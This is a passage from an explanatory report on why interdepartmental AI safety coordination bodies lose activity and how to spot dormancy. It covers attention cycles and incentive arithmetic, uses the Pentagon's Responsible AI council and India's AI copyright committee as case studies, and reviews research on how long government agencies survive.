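# Keeping National AI Safety Coordination Bodies Active Across Government Departments

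## What national AI coordination bodies are and why their activity declines

Artificial intelligence affects the work of almost every government department. A health ministry approves diagnostic software, a labour ministry handles complaints about automated hiring, a financial regulator supervises lending models, and a security agency worries about misuse. None of them has all the necessary powers or expertise. Many governments have therefore set up a coordination body, meaning a standing committee, council or institute through which several departments align their work on AI safety or governance. A ministry, agency or regulator with a seat on it is a member department. The member that chairs or hosts it is the lead department. Its secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, draft papers and follow up on decisions.

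Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, called this type of institution a coordinator and distinguished it from institutions that analyse, develop or investigate. A coordinator has no political agenda of its own. It helps members to exchange and align their work, and it takes over some of their organising as a kind of back office. Stix added that it still has influence, because some members' projects fall outside the common line it helps them find and lose support. Stix had mostly international and European bodies in mind, where nobody can order a member to cooperate. Inside one government, the head of government or the cabinet can do so, but that authority helps only while they take an interest.

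National AI coordination bodies come in four kinds, which differ mainly in their membership. A council of ministers, such as Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters, can commit departments on the spot because its members run them. But ministers have little time to meet, so officials have to do everything between meetings. A working group of officials, such as the US Chief AI Officers Council, knows the detail and can meet more often, but it cannot resolve a dispute between two ministers.

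An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI systems and develops methods for evaluating their risks. Some, such as Japan's, are steered by a council of departments but have their own staff. Such an institute can keep publishing reports after the departments on its council have lost interest, so its output is poor evidence of whether they are coordinating. An outside advisory committee, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which US law has provided for since January 2021, consists of academics, company staff and other people from outside the departments. Strictly speaking, it doesn't coordinate anything, but it matters here because a minister can point to an active advisory committee when the departments themselves have stopped meeting.

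Governments rely on coordination to very different degrees. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up the Strategy Headquarters, provides for a national plan, and uses guidance and public disclosure instead of fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, creates planning and coordination institutions and imposes binding duties on companies. The United Kingdom has no general AI regulator and asks its existing regulators to apply five common principles within their own mandates, so how consistently the principles are interpreted for a British company depends on how well those regulators coordinate.

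### Why activity falls after the founding

A dormant coordination body no longer meets or produces work, but it can keep its name, web page and charter (the document that sets its purpose, members, meeting frequency and decision rules) for years. Several causes lead to dormancy, and each makes the others worse.

Political attention to an issue fades over time. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public's view of most domestic crises follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, more than it follows changes in real conditions. In the first of his five stages, the problem exists but few people notice it. Alarm and enthusiasm follow, then a growing awareness of what progress would cost, then a gradual loss of interest. By the final stage the issue has left the centre of attention, often with the problem still unsolved. Downs observed that institutions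 governments create at the peak of interest "almost always persist". He relied on his own impressions rather than measurement, and his main example, the environment, had not yet gone through the full cycle. Gupta (2015) places the article amid rising concern about the environment, soon after the first Earth Day.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on changes to US federal government organisations. It sorted by policy area and decade the 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions that Peters and Hogwood could find from March 1933 to July 1982. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Environment had 67 per cent of its events in the 1970s, while natural resources, the most evenly spread area, had 29 per cent in its busiest decade. The peaks came either while public concern was highest or just after. If that holds for AI, a body founded in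 response to public alarm starts work at about the time the alarm begins to fade.

Peters and Hogwood also found that activity fell after the peak but stayed above its earlier level, by an average of 66 per cent across five policy areas. That figure is too high because their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, twelve and a half years. Per year, their counts show that transport organisations changed less often after the 1960s peak than before it (about 1.8 events against 2.2), while welfare organisations changed about twice as often. Their finding that new organisations were typically replaced by successors is more solid. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s.

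Peters and Hogwood's findings suggest that an AI committee will probably survive in some form or pass its work to a successor. But they mostly counted bureaus and offices with budgets and staff, which many committees lack. Their data also record no event when an organisation simply continues, whether it is active or inactive.

Governments can also stay interested in AI but change which AI issues they prioritize. Prabhakar and colleagues record that the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, its main order on AI safety and security, in January 2025, and that a month later the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with a mandate focused on serious security risks. A committee whose charter names the old priority loses ministers' support even though they still care about AI.

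Activity also declines when the founding officials leave. An official who negotiated the charter knows which promises the member departments made outside it, whom to call in each department, and which disputes everyone agreed to leave alone. A successor inherits the recurring meetings but not this knowledge. Officials in many civil services change posts every few years, so most of the original members can be gone before the body finishes its first big project.

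Activity declines partly because a new body soon finishes its easy work. A few good drafters can write a national strategy, agree on ethical principles and list which department does what, and these documents require little of member departments. Sharing reports of AI failures, running joint exercises and checking systems after deployment are harder because they never end, need specialists and require departments to show one another their own mistakes. Stix pointed out that more members can mean more time spent on early discussion and mutual understanding before anyone acts, so a large committee may spend its period of high attention agreeing on terms.

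### Each department pays, every department gains

The remaining cause is that a department that contributes does all the work but receives only part of the benefit. This would be a problem even if attention never faded and nobody ever left. In a hypothetical body of twelve departments, one spends 20 staff-days writing a checklist for buying AI systems that saves every member, itself included, 4 days. Together the members save 48 days, well over twice the time spent, but the department that wrote the checklist ends up 16 days worse off. A head of unit who answers only for that unit's time will not write it.

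The incentive to hold back is the same however many other departments contribute. If k others contribute, a department that also contributes ends up with 4k + 4 − 20 days, while one that holds back ends up with 4k, which is 16 days more. Yet if all twelve contribute, each spends 20 days and receives 48, leaving it 28 days better off than if nobody had contributed. Adding a thirteenth department does not help, because it raises the total gain from each contribution to 52 days but leaves the contributing department's own share at 4.

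Because departments meet again the following year, the arrangement can hold together for a while. Suppose that all twelve contribute once a year, and that everyone stops for good after anyone defaults. A department that defaults gains 44 days that year without contributing, and nothing afterwards. A department that keeps contributing gains a net 28 days each year for as long as the arrangement lasts. If the official in charge thinks there is a probability p that the arrangement will still be running a year later, contributing is worth 28/(1 − p) days on average, which is more than 44 when p is above roughly 36 per cent.

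That is a low bar, which suggests why a new body with a minister behind it can rely on goodwill, and why that goodwill can end abruptly. Fading attention and departing founders both lower p, and an official who sees other departments losing faith has reason to lower it further. The assumption that everyone stops after a single default is also optimistic, because with twelve members one missing paper is easy to overlook, and few officials would end a useful arrangement to punish it.

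The result would change if the work or the benefits were distributed differently. If a secretariat did 17 of the 20 days of work, the contributing department would spend 3 days and gain 4, so it would need no further persuasion. If the checklist were worth 25 days to the lead department for its own use, that department would write it regardless of the others, though the body would then depend on one department's needs.

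Departments also have motives that the arithmetic leaves out. A regulator may attend to defend its mandate, and a minister may want the credit. Those motives favour turning up over doing the work, so attendance will probably last longer than written contributions. Members also benefit unequally. Stix, again writing about international bodies, noted that efforts with more resources can dominate the common position or hedge by joining several coordination arrangements at once. A small department whose concerns fell outside that position might get one day from the checklist instead of four.

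### How many countries have coordination arrangements

A recent count comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme. The writing group came from Chinese universities and institutes and the Conference itself, and contributors included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. China is one of the 24 countries in the sample, but the group published no ranking or overall country scores.

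The group used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 to answer many yes-or-no questions about each country. From the answers, it placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". More than half of the countries reached that level for cross-agency coordination and dedicated regulation, but only 7 of 24 did for organisation, resources and implementation capacity.

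The published totals imply that 13 of the 24 countries reached tier S or A on coordination. Across the four indicators on institutions, countries reached those tiers in 51 per cent of 96 assessments, or 49. Standards account for 16 of these and resources for 7, which leaves 26 for coordination and laws. More than half of the countries reached those tiers on each of these two indicators, so each must account for exactly 13. At least six countries therefore have what the group regards as stable coordination without the resources to match.

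The appendix shows how little activity a country needs to pass. The coordination indicator asks whether:

- the country has a national coordinating body, or a lead department that law or policy has designated;
- that body or department has written responsibilities or procedures;
- an authority has formal powers to regulate AI;
- the country has an AI safety institute or an equivalent;
- the coordinating body or lead department has published records of meetings, decisions or other outputs since 2024;
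- the regulator has issued guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024;
- several departments have acted jointly.

Tier S requires all seven. Tier A requires only a coordinating body and a regulator with formal powers, provided that either has published something since 2024. A country whose council last met in 2022 is therefore in tier A if its regulator issued AI guidance in 2025. Even published minutes are weak evidence of current activity, because a single set from early 2024 still meets the requirement in August 2026. So does a document that the lead department wrote alone. The count can also miss active committees, since a country with a busy committee but no AI regulator and no public record of joint action stays in tier B. The 13 countries have arrangements in place, but it is unclear how many have active committees.

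The figure of 7 also needs careful reading, because a country can reach tier A on resources without a dedicated budget. The country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI, and one further item, such as a dedicated budget or a training programme for civil servants. A country that funds a large secretariat could still miss tier A if it has no binding rules for its own AI use.

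Other results in the same assessment fit the idea that the easy work comes first. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only 7 had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises, 6 for reporting incidents and 5 for controlling deployment. The World Internet Conference writing group linked uneven progress in safety research and adversarial testing to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. The assessment is a snapshot, so it cannot establish the order in which any country did these things, and many of the harder tasks belong to regulators rather than coordination bodies.

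The evaluation framework by Prabhakar and colleagues, with information current to August 2026, covers coordination under institutional capacity and authority. Evaluators ask whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, suitable powers, staff, expertise and stable funding, and separately whether it can coordinate with other bodies. Scores run from 1, where a defined search finds no relevant provision, to 5, where the documents specify who acts, how, and with what scope and review. Evaluators mark an item "not scorable" when the evidence is inconclusive.

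With the default weights, the institutional criterion makes up one-thirtieth of the total score, and coordination is only one part of that criterion. A country that rose from 1 to 5 on the criterion would raise its overall score by only 0.13. The criterion's own score is therefore more useful than the total for judging coordination.

Prabhakar and colleagues score what governments have written down. They acknowledge that a carefully drafted law can therefore score well despite weak enforcement, and that an effective institution can score badly if it lacks detailed published rules. Two departments that settle matters by telephone every week, for example, would leave almost nothing to score. The team has not yet applied the rubric to complete national portfolios, so no country has a full result. They suggest reassessing every year, which would catch a rewritten mandate but could easily miss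 a committee that had stopped meeting while its mandate stayed the same.

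## How to recognise a body that is going dormant

A dormant body can keep its mandate, so meeting dates, attendance lists, promised papers, vacancies and lists of agreed actions are better evidence of whether it is still active. An outsider can find some of these in published minutes, answers to parliament and audit reports. A new chair can see nearly all of them and can also ask the member departments what they last used the body for.

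### Early and late signs

The order of these signs is based on reasoning about how committees work, not on measurement, and a sudden reorganisation could make them all appear at once.

The rank of those who attend probably falls first, because a director who has lost interest can send a deputy without explaining why. A deputy often cannot commit the department's money or staff, so the committee starts referring questions back to departments instead of settling them. Governments also use rank to show interest. In 2022 the US Department of Defense replaced its AI steering group, which sat at three-star level (one step below the top rank of general or admiral), with a council at four-star level. Greg Allen, a former director at the Pentagon's AI centre, called this the "clearest sign yet" that leaders thought the subject deserved their time, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI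 governance body*. A fall in rank suggests the opposite, but only if attendees rank below what the charter designates for their seats, so a working group of testing specialists is healthy when testing specialists attend.

Unfinished action items start to pile up at about the same time. Every active committee has some, so the number to watch is how many have reappeared in two or more sets of minutes without progress. Sometimes a member doesn't know it has a task. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies were unaware that the White House had designated them to carry out duties on AI regulation. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, GAO recommended in December 2023 that the White House science office inform them, but the office disagreed because the executive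 order behind the designation did not require it to. A new chair can avoid this by asking each member to list its own tasks and comparing the answers with the minutes.

Secretariat vacancies also appear early but are hard to interpret, because healthy offices have them too. They are a warning sign when nobody is recruiting, or when whoever controls the budget has said the posts will stay empty. Papers already under way may still come out for some months, which hides the shortage.

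Overdue papers and longer gaps between meetings tend to come later, though they are often the first signs visible from outside. How much a gap matters depends on the body's usual schedule. Six weeks without a meeting is about three missed meetings for a fortnightly committee and none for a council that meets twice a year. One late paper is weak evidence unless nobody has set a new date for it.

The last sign is probably that members start solving shared problems alone. When two departments each write guidance on the same question, they have usually stopped expecting anything from the committee. By then, more meetings may not be enough to revive it, because each department has its own version to defend.

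### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council

Most of these signs appeared together at the US Department of Defense. The department calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Its Responsible AI Working Council has been the permanent forum for working-level officials on the subject since May 2021, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A small Responsible AI Division runs the council from within the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which leads on AI across the department.

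GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to congressional committees dated 14 October 2026, describes a 2022 implementation plan, the Pathway, under which the CDAO provides guidance and policy while the department's components (the military services, defence agencies and similar parts) do most of the implementing. Components therefore face many of the same problems separately and need somewhere to compare answers.

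The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that CDAO officials told GAO other priorities had kept the division from organising meetings. They named guidance on generative AI and contributions to government-wide resources on managing AI risk, so the division was still doing AI safety work while its council was dormant. A small team with a document to deliver will easily put off scheduling meetings.

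Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny reported that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, and that Air Force officials struggled to obtain other components' practices while building their own governance structure, a clear instance of a member solving a shared problem alone. Six of the ten components that GAO surveyed said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the department's six Responsible AI "tenets", its priority areas for implementation. This evidence is officials' testimony about their own difficulties. GAO cautioned that its survey does not generalise to the whole department, and nobody measured the gap's effects.

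Staffing was thin as well. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. CDAO officials expected to leave the rest empty while the office restructured. The restructuring came after the department placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, the same month the council resumed. Until then the officer had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-highest official. The vacancies may explain only part of the council's lapse, or none of it, because the staffing figure dates from after the lapse and officials blamed competing priorities.

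Of the 64 lines of effort in the Pathway, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, about four years after the plan began. According to GAO, one of the first to be finished was naming a Responsible AI lead in each component. This fits the tendency of new bodies to complete their easy work first. The 29 incomplete lines of effort are not all failures of the council, because the Pathway assigned its work to many organisations and some of the tasks may not be overdue.

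GAO also asked officials about ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage. These answers cannot be attributed to the missed meetings. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction, so components could have departed from them even if the council had met every month.

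GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency in a charter, which the council had lacked throughout. Without one, GAO warned, the council is "at risk of lapsing again". If no document sets a schedule, no meeting is officially late and nobody has to explain why it didn't happen. At a May 2025 hearing, during the gap, Representative Don Bacon had similarly complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" across the department. GAO also recommended addressing the division's staffing needs.

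The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but its own officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts, so the value of that agreement is doubtful. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes two earlier GAO recommendations that also remained open as of May 2026. One was to specify which organisations handle particular AI collaboration duties, and the other was to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act.

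GAO publishes progress on its recommendations, so anyone can follow what happens next. Readers need the full entries to see what GAO counted as progress. For one 2022 recommendation, GAO accepted that the department had met the intent by putting principles from GAO's accountability framework into a 2023 strategy and giving directions to components in guidance. By the same standard, the department could satisfy the new recommendation by issuing a charter, even if the council then met no more often.

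The Pentagon's council joins parts of a single department, which limits the comparison with national bodies. All its members answer to one Secretary, who could order them to attend. Members of a national committee answer to different ministers, so a lapse there may be harder to reverse. The council's meetings also restarted during a GAO review that ran from September 2024 to October 2026. It is unclear whether the review prompted the restart, but a committee that no auditor is examining could stay dormant for longer.

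### India's committee on AI and copyright

The Pentagon's lapse became public more than a year after it ended. Outsiders could follow an Indian committee's decline more easily because its chair had announced a date.

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade formed the committee on 28 April 2025 to examine whether copyright law could deal with AI. Its eight members included legal experts, academics and industry representatives, with Himani Pande, an additional secretary in the department, as chair. This membership makes it closer to an outside advisory committee than to a body made up of government departments. It met every two weeks while preparing its first paper, which the government released on 8 December 2025. The paper proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had accessed legally, in return for payments to rights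 holders.

Three days later, Pande told reporters that a second paper, on whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted and who its author would be, would follow in about two months (Business Standard, *DPIIT's second paper on copyrighted content in AI likely in two months*, 2025). But the committee's meetings became sporadic. By 4 October 2026 the paper had not been published, and members said the committee had not met since June (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026).

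The two-month deadline for the second paper was ambitious from the start. The first paper had taken a little over seven months, or about 16 meetings at a fortnightly pace, and two months allowed for only four. The department then extended the public consultation on the first paper to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). That was within days of the second paper's due date, so the committee had many responses to review just as it should have been finishing the new draft. A delay of a month or two would have meant very little, but by October the paper was nearly eight months late, and a committee that isn't meeting is unlikely to catch up.

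The missed date in February was a public warning four months before the last known meeting. The official account was less useful. The government told the lower house of parliament that the panel was analysing responses to its first paper, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Studying AI's Impact On Copyright; Organic Farming Support Expanded In AP*, but staff can do that work after a committee has stopped meeting. A member of parliament who wants to know whether a committee is active would do better to ask for the dates of its last and next meetings.

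The committee does not seem to have stopped because its job was done, although its first paper covered much of its formal task, which was to review the law, recommend changes and prepare a working paper for consultation. A temporary committee should stop when its work is done, but this one had announced a second paper, and its own members described the silence to a newspaper, which people seldom do when a committee has closed as planned.

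### Signs that mislead

A body can meet often without deciding anything. When the Pentagon created its four-star council, Allen asked which issues it would decide and which it would only make recommendations on. The group it replaced had been mainly advisory. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy chief digital and AI officer, told FedScoop that her office was ready to make whatever decisions the Deputy Secretary chose to delegate, which didn't settle the question. A council whose authority is unsettled can spend its meetings on briefings. A chair can check for this by counting the decisions in the past year's minutes that changed what a member department did.

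Meeting counts also become less informative once a charter sets a minimum, because a chair under pressure can satisfy the requirement with a short call. GAO's remedy for the Pentagon council is still sensible, since a required meeting is harder to forget, but an auditor who returns in two years should check the agendas as well as the meeting dates.

A body may also go quiet because its work has moved elsewhere. When the department set up the CDAO, more than 20 working groups, forums and similar groups on data and AI came under it, and Palmieri said that the office was bringing the governing forums together under one council. Someone tracking only one of the old groups might have wrongly recorded it as dormant. Finding out where a body's files and members went can help avoid this mistake.

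Departments that build their own structures have not necessarily given up on the shared body, though it can look that way. Nine of the ten components in GAO's survey had set up AI oversight bodies or taken steps towards them, and the Pathway expected components to do the implementing. The Air Force's difficulty in obtaining what others had already worked out was better evidence of a problem.

### A worked check

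A hypothetical coordination body has twelve member departments. Its charter calls for six meetings a year, a director from each department, and at least eight directors present for any binding decision. A new chair arrives at the end of the third year and compiles the following figures from the files.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings held, of 6 planned | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Seats filled by a director, of 12 (average) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
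| Binding decisions | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Action items carried over at least twice | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Papers published, of 3 planned | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Secretariat posts filled, of 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The attendance list already pointed to trouble in the second year, although an outsider who counted only meetings and papers would have seen a perfect record. Binding decisions required at least eight of the twelve directors to be present, which is why a modest fall in the rank of those attending did so much damage. If each director attends independently with the same probability p, the chance that at least eight are present is the sum, for k from 8 to 12, of C(12, k) p^k (1 − p)^(12 − k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k directors from twelve. With p at 10/12 the chance is about 96 per cent. At 7/12 it is 39 per cent, and at 4/12 it is 2 per cent. Average attendance by directors fell by less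 than a third between the first and second years, while the share of meetings able to decide anything fell by more than half.

In practice, departments don't decide independently whether to attend. Directors tend to come when a minister is expected or a rival department will be there, so even a body that averages four departments might occasionally reach eight. If the same four come each time, they could carry on useful work as a smaller group, but a changing set of four can't build on the previous meeting.

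The chair should also consider whether the work had become more technical, making deputies the right people to send. If so, the deputies should have been finishing tasks, even though the charter kept them from taking binding decisions. Stale action items instead rose from one to nine, which counts against that explanation. But three of the five secretariat posts were empty, so some items may have stalled because nobody was following up. The quickest way to check is to ask the departments responsible for three of the nine items whether they knew the task was theirs and whether anyone had reminded them.

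## What older coordination bodies show about survival

The Pentagon's council lapsed in its fourth year and India's copyright committee in its second. AI bodies are too new to show whether that is usual, or what happens to coordination bodies over several decades. Older government organisations have a longer record, but most of it concerns agencies with their own staff and duties rather than committees that several departments share.

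The US federal government has the best-studied record, and its official handbook, the *United States Government Manual*, lists the agencies that have ended since 1933.

### How often agencies end

Kaufman (1976) concluded in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* that government agencies can die but generally last. He tested political scientists' long-held assumption that agencies almost never die by comparing the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. About 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies had gone, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010).

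*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports Kaufman's result as 27 agencies ended out of 421, or 6 per cent rather than 15. The difference probably comes from the denominator. If 27 agencies were 15 per cent of the 1923 group, that group had about 180 members. The other 240 or so must have come from the 1973 list, and agencies that existed in 1973 had almost no time to end before Kaufman published. The 15 per cent figure is therefore the fairer summary.

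Even 15 per cent is probably too low as a general death rate, because an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations that the government set up between 1933 and 1936 under the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Just over half lasted 12 years or less, and Kaufman's method would have missed them all. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

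Lewis instead tracked agencies from their creation. He used the manual to list 426 that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, and recorded when each one ended. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis called this 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, which summarises his article.

The two results are easier to compare as yearly rates. Lewis's main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one year counts as one), so about 3.9 per cent of agencies ended in an average year. Kaufman's loss of 15 per cent over 50 years is equivalent to about 0.3 per cent a year, roughly a twelfth of Lewis's rate. Much of the gap probably comes from the short-lived agencies that Kaufman missed. Lewis also accepted that agencies created after 1945 might be less durable than older ones.

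Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on with part of the old work. He did not count a new name alone or a move of the whole agency to another department. Many of his 251 endings were therefore replacements, as one would expect from Peters and Hogwood's counts. For example, when Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

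Organisational death rates may also be higher in the US than elsewhere, so the 3.9 per cent figure may not apply in other countries. Glor (2013) searched for published studies of organisational deaths, found 33, and kept the 21 that passed two rounds of screening. The US federal government had the highest average rate, ahead of the private sector.

### What raises the risk

To find out what makes an agency more likely to end, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying the time until an event. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The model takes the form

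h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where t is the agency's age, h₀(t) is a baseline risk at that age, and each x is a characteristic of the agency or its surroundings. If x is either 0 or 1, its coefficient b multiplies the risk by e^b. For a president from a different party than the one in office at the founding, b was 0.52, so the risk was about 67 per cent higher. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders were then less likely to hold either.

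These effects are largest when combined. According to Lewis, an agency that one party founded while controlling both branches, and that later operated under the other party's control of both, was about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers also tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted media attention. Whether an agency met its performance targets made no measurable difference to its survival.

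A founder may be able to choose whether a body is created by statute (an act of the legislature), though not who wins the next election. Kaufman found that a statutory basis made no difference to survival, whereas Lewis found that it roughly halved the risk of termination. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed a cleaned version of Lewis's data, covering 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. Compared with agencies created by a president's executive order, those created by statute had about a third of the risk, and those created by departmental order had about two-thirds.

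The New Deal organisations give weaker support. Those founded by law lasted 36.9 years on average and the rest 22.8, but Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of a statute after allowing for other characteristics. With only 63 organisations, they could easily have missed a real effect. All these comparisons may also overstate how much a law protects a body, because legislators pass laws for bodies that many of them want and might have defended anyway.

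Coordination bodies can end under the party that created them as well as under hostile successors. Of the New Deal organisations that ended, 83 per cent did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress. This is partly because Democrats held both throughout the organisations' first decade. Eight of the 63 were also relief organisations, whose purpose faded as the Depression eased. Even so, Democratic governments abolished, merged or split many of the organisations their own party had created.

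### The age at which agencies end

Downs argued in 1967 that bureaus become safer as they grow older, which would put the newest at the greatest risk. Carpenter and Lewis disagreed, arguing that politicians know little about a new agency and learn about it mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, politicians have a reason to wait until they know more.

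In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician keeps a running estimate of how much harm an agency will do through failure or disloyalty, and closes the agency when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold exceeds the loss from closing the agency by the value of waiting for more information. The risk of closure therefore starts near zero and rises as bad news accumulates. It later falls because the agencies that remain are mostly those with few failures.

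The data broadly matched this pattern, with the highest risk at about five years, but the exact age is uncertain. The risk in year two was statistically indistinguishable from the risk in year five, and two of the fitted curves put the peak somewhere between 5 and 12 years. The article's abstract gives five years, but its conclusion gives 12. Year one appeared safer than year five, but the difference was only just significant at the 10 per cent level.

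Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies ended more often during budget surpluses than during deficits. Closing an agency costs money at first, for example in severance pay and concessions to its supporters, even though politicians usually justify closures as savings. Closing a committee of officials from existing departments involves almost none of these costs, so a deficit probably would not protect it in the same way.

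Boin and colleagues also found that the effect of having a board or commission at the top changed with an organisation's age. This is relevant because a coordination body is usually a council of some kind. Thirty of the 63 New Deal organisations had a board. In the fuller of two models, having one raised the risk of termination until about 6.4 years and lowered it afterwards. The coefficient was 3.447 − 1.851 ln(t), where t is age in years. Taken literally, this gives an organisation with a board nearly nine times the risk of an otherwise similar one without at two years, and about a fifth of the risk at 15.

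Those multiples are very rough, because the standard errors are about half the size of the coefficients. Most AI coordination bodies are still young enough to be in the higher-risk age range. But a New Deal board typically ran an organisation with its own employees, whereas the members of an AI council have full-time jobs in their own departments and lose little if the council has a bad year.

### Design choices with unclear effects

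A sunset clause ends a body on a set date unless the government renews it. Boin and colleagues studied New Deal organisations, 11 of which had a sunset clause, and found no significant effect of the clause on survival. Their estimate was 0.581 with a standard error of 0.413, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.23 to 1.39. The risk of a body ending could therefore be anywhere from a fifth lower with a clause to four times as high. The data are too thin to show whether a sunset clause shortens a body's life.

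Some organisations outlived their end dates, and Boin and colleagues speculated about why. Critics may leave a body alone if they expect it to expire. Its staff may work harder to prove that it deserves renewal, or its patrons may decide that an extension suits them. Founders might also set an end date mainly to reassure critics.

The evidence on distance from the president is no clearer. Lewis's later work suggested that agencies further from the president last longer. Boin and colleagues reproduced this at first, with each step away from the president on a five-point scale lowering the risk of termination by about 20 per cent. Once they allowed for the type of work an organisation did, closeness to the president protected it for about 4.4 years and harmed it afterwards. When they replaced the scale with a simple measure of whether the organisation sat inside the executive structure, the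 same 63 organisations showed the opposite pattern, with distance helping at first and becoming harmful after about 14 years.

Boin and colleagues concluded that founders should build an organisation that can adapt instead of trying to protect it for ever. This seems sensible, but they did not measure adaptation. They inferred that it mattered because design did not fully explain survival.

### Why these counts miss idle committees

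All these researchers counted organisations that legally existed. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual to list. Many interdepartmental committees would fall into one of those groups, so a high survival rate among agencies is weak evidence that committees survive.

The counts also leave out dormant agencies. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that an agency can be "effectively dead" after budget cuts while it still exists in law. They excluded such cases partly because they thought them rare and partly because these cuts often come before a formal closure. That is reasonable for an agency with a thousand employees, because somebody will notice that it has stopped working, but a committee can go dormant when its chair doesn't schedule the next meeting.

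The model of agency closure suggests why dormancy might be more common among committees. Politicians delay closing an agency because the decision is costly and hard to reverse. Letting a committee lapse costs almost nothing, and in principle a new chair could call a meeting the next month. With no reason to wait, politicians may let committees lapse even in the early years, when the model predicts few agency closures. The early lapse of India's committee fits this reasoning, though one case can't confirm it.

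Counting the committees that legally exist could overstate how many are active. Suppose a government sets up 100 committees and formally ends 3.9 per cent of them each year, the average rate in Lewis's data. After five years, about 82 still exist. If another 10 per cent of the active committees stop meeting each year and none revives, only about 48 are still active, so a researcher who checked the official list would overestimate the number by about 34. The 10 per cent is invented, because nobody has measured the true rate.

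A legal count can also exaggerate how often coordination ends. Wilson Quarterly gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, which the US government set up in 1973. Another body, the Economic Policy Board, absorbed it a year later. Lewis's method counts the council as ending after one year, but departments interested in economic coordination may have noticed little more than a change of name and chair. An auditor therefore can't learn much about whether departments still work together by counting the coordination bodies that end.

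### The US Interagency Council on Homelessness

The US Interagency Council on Homelessness had most of the protections that founders of AI bodies might want. Congress created it in 1987 "to make sure that the federal response to homelessness is coordinated", as its former executive director Jeff Olivet told Michigan Public (2025), and to reduce duplication across agencies. It had its own secretariat of fewer than 20 people and an annual budget of just over $4 million. At nearly 40 years old, it was well past the ages at which the agency studies found the greatest risk.

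On 14 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed the White House executive order *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025). It eliminated the non-statutory functions of several government bodies as far as the law allowed and reduced their statutory functions to the legal minimum. The homelessness council was one of these bodies, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025).

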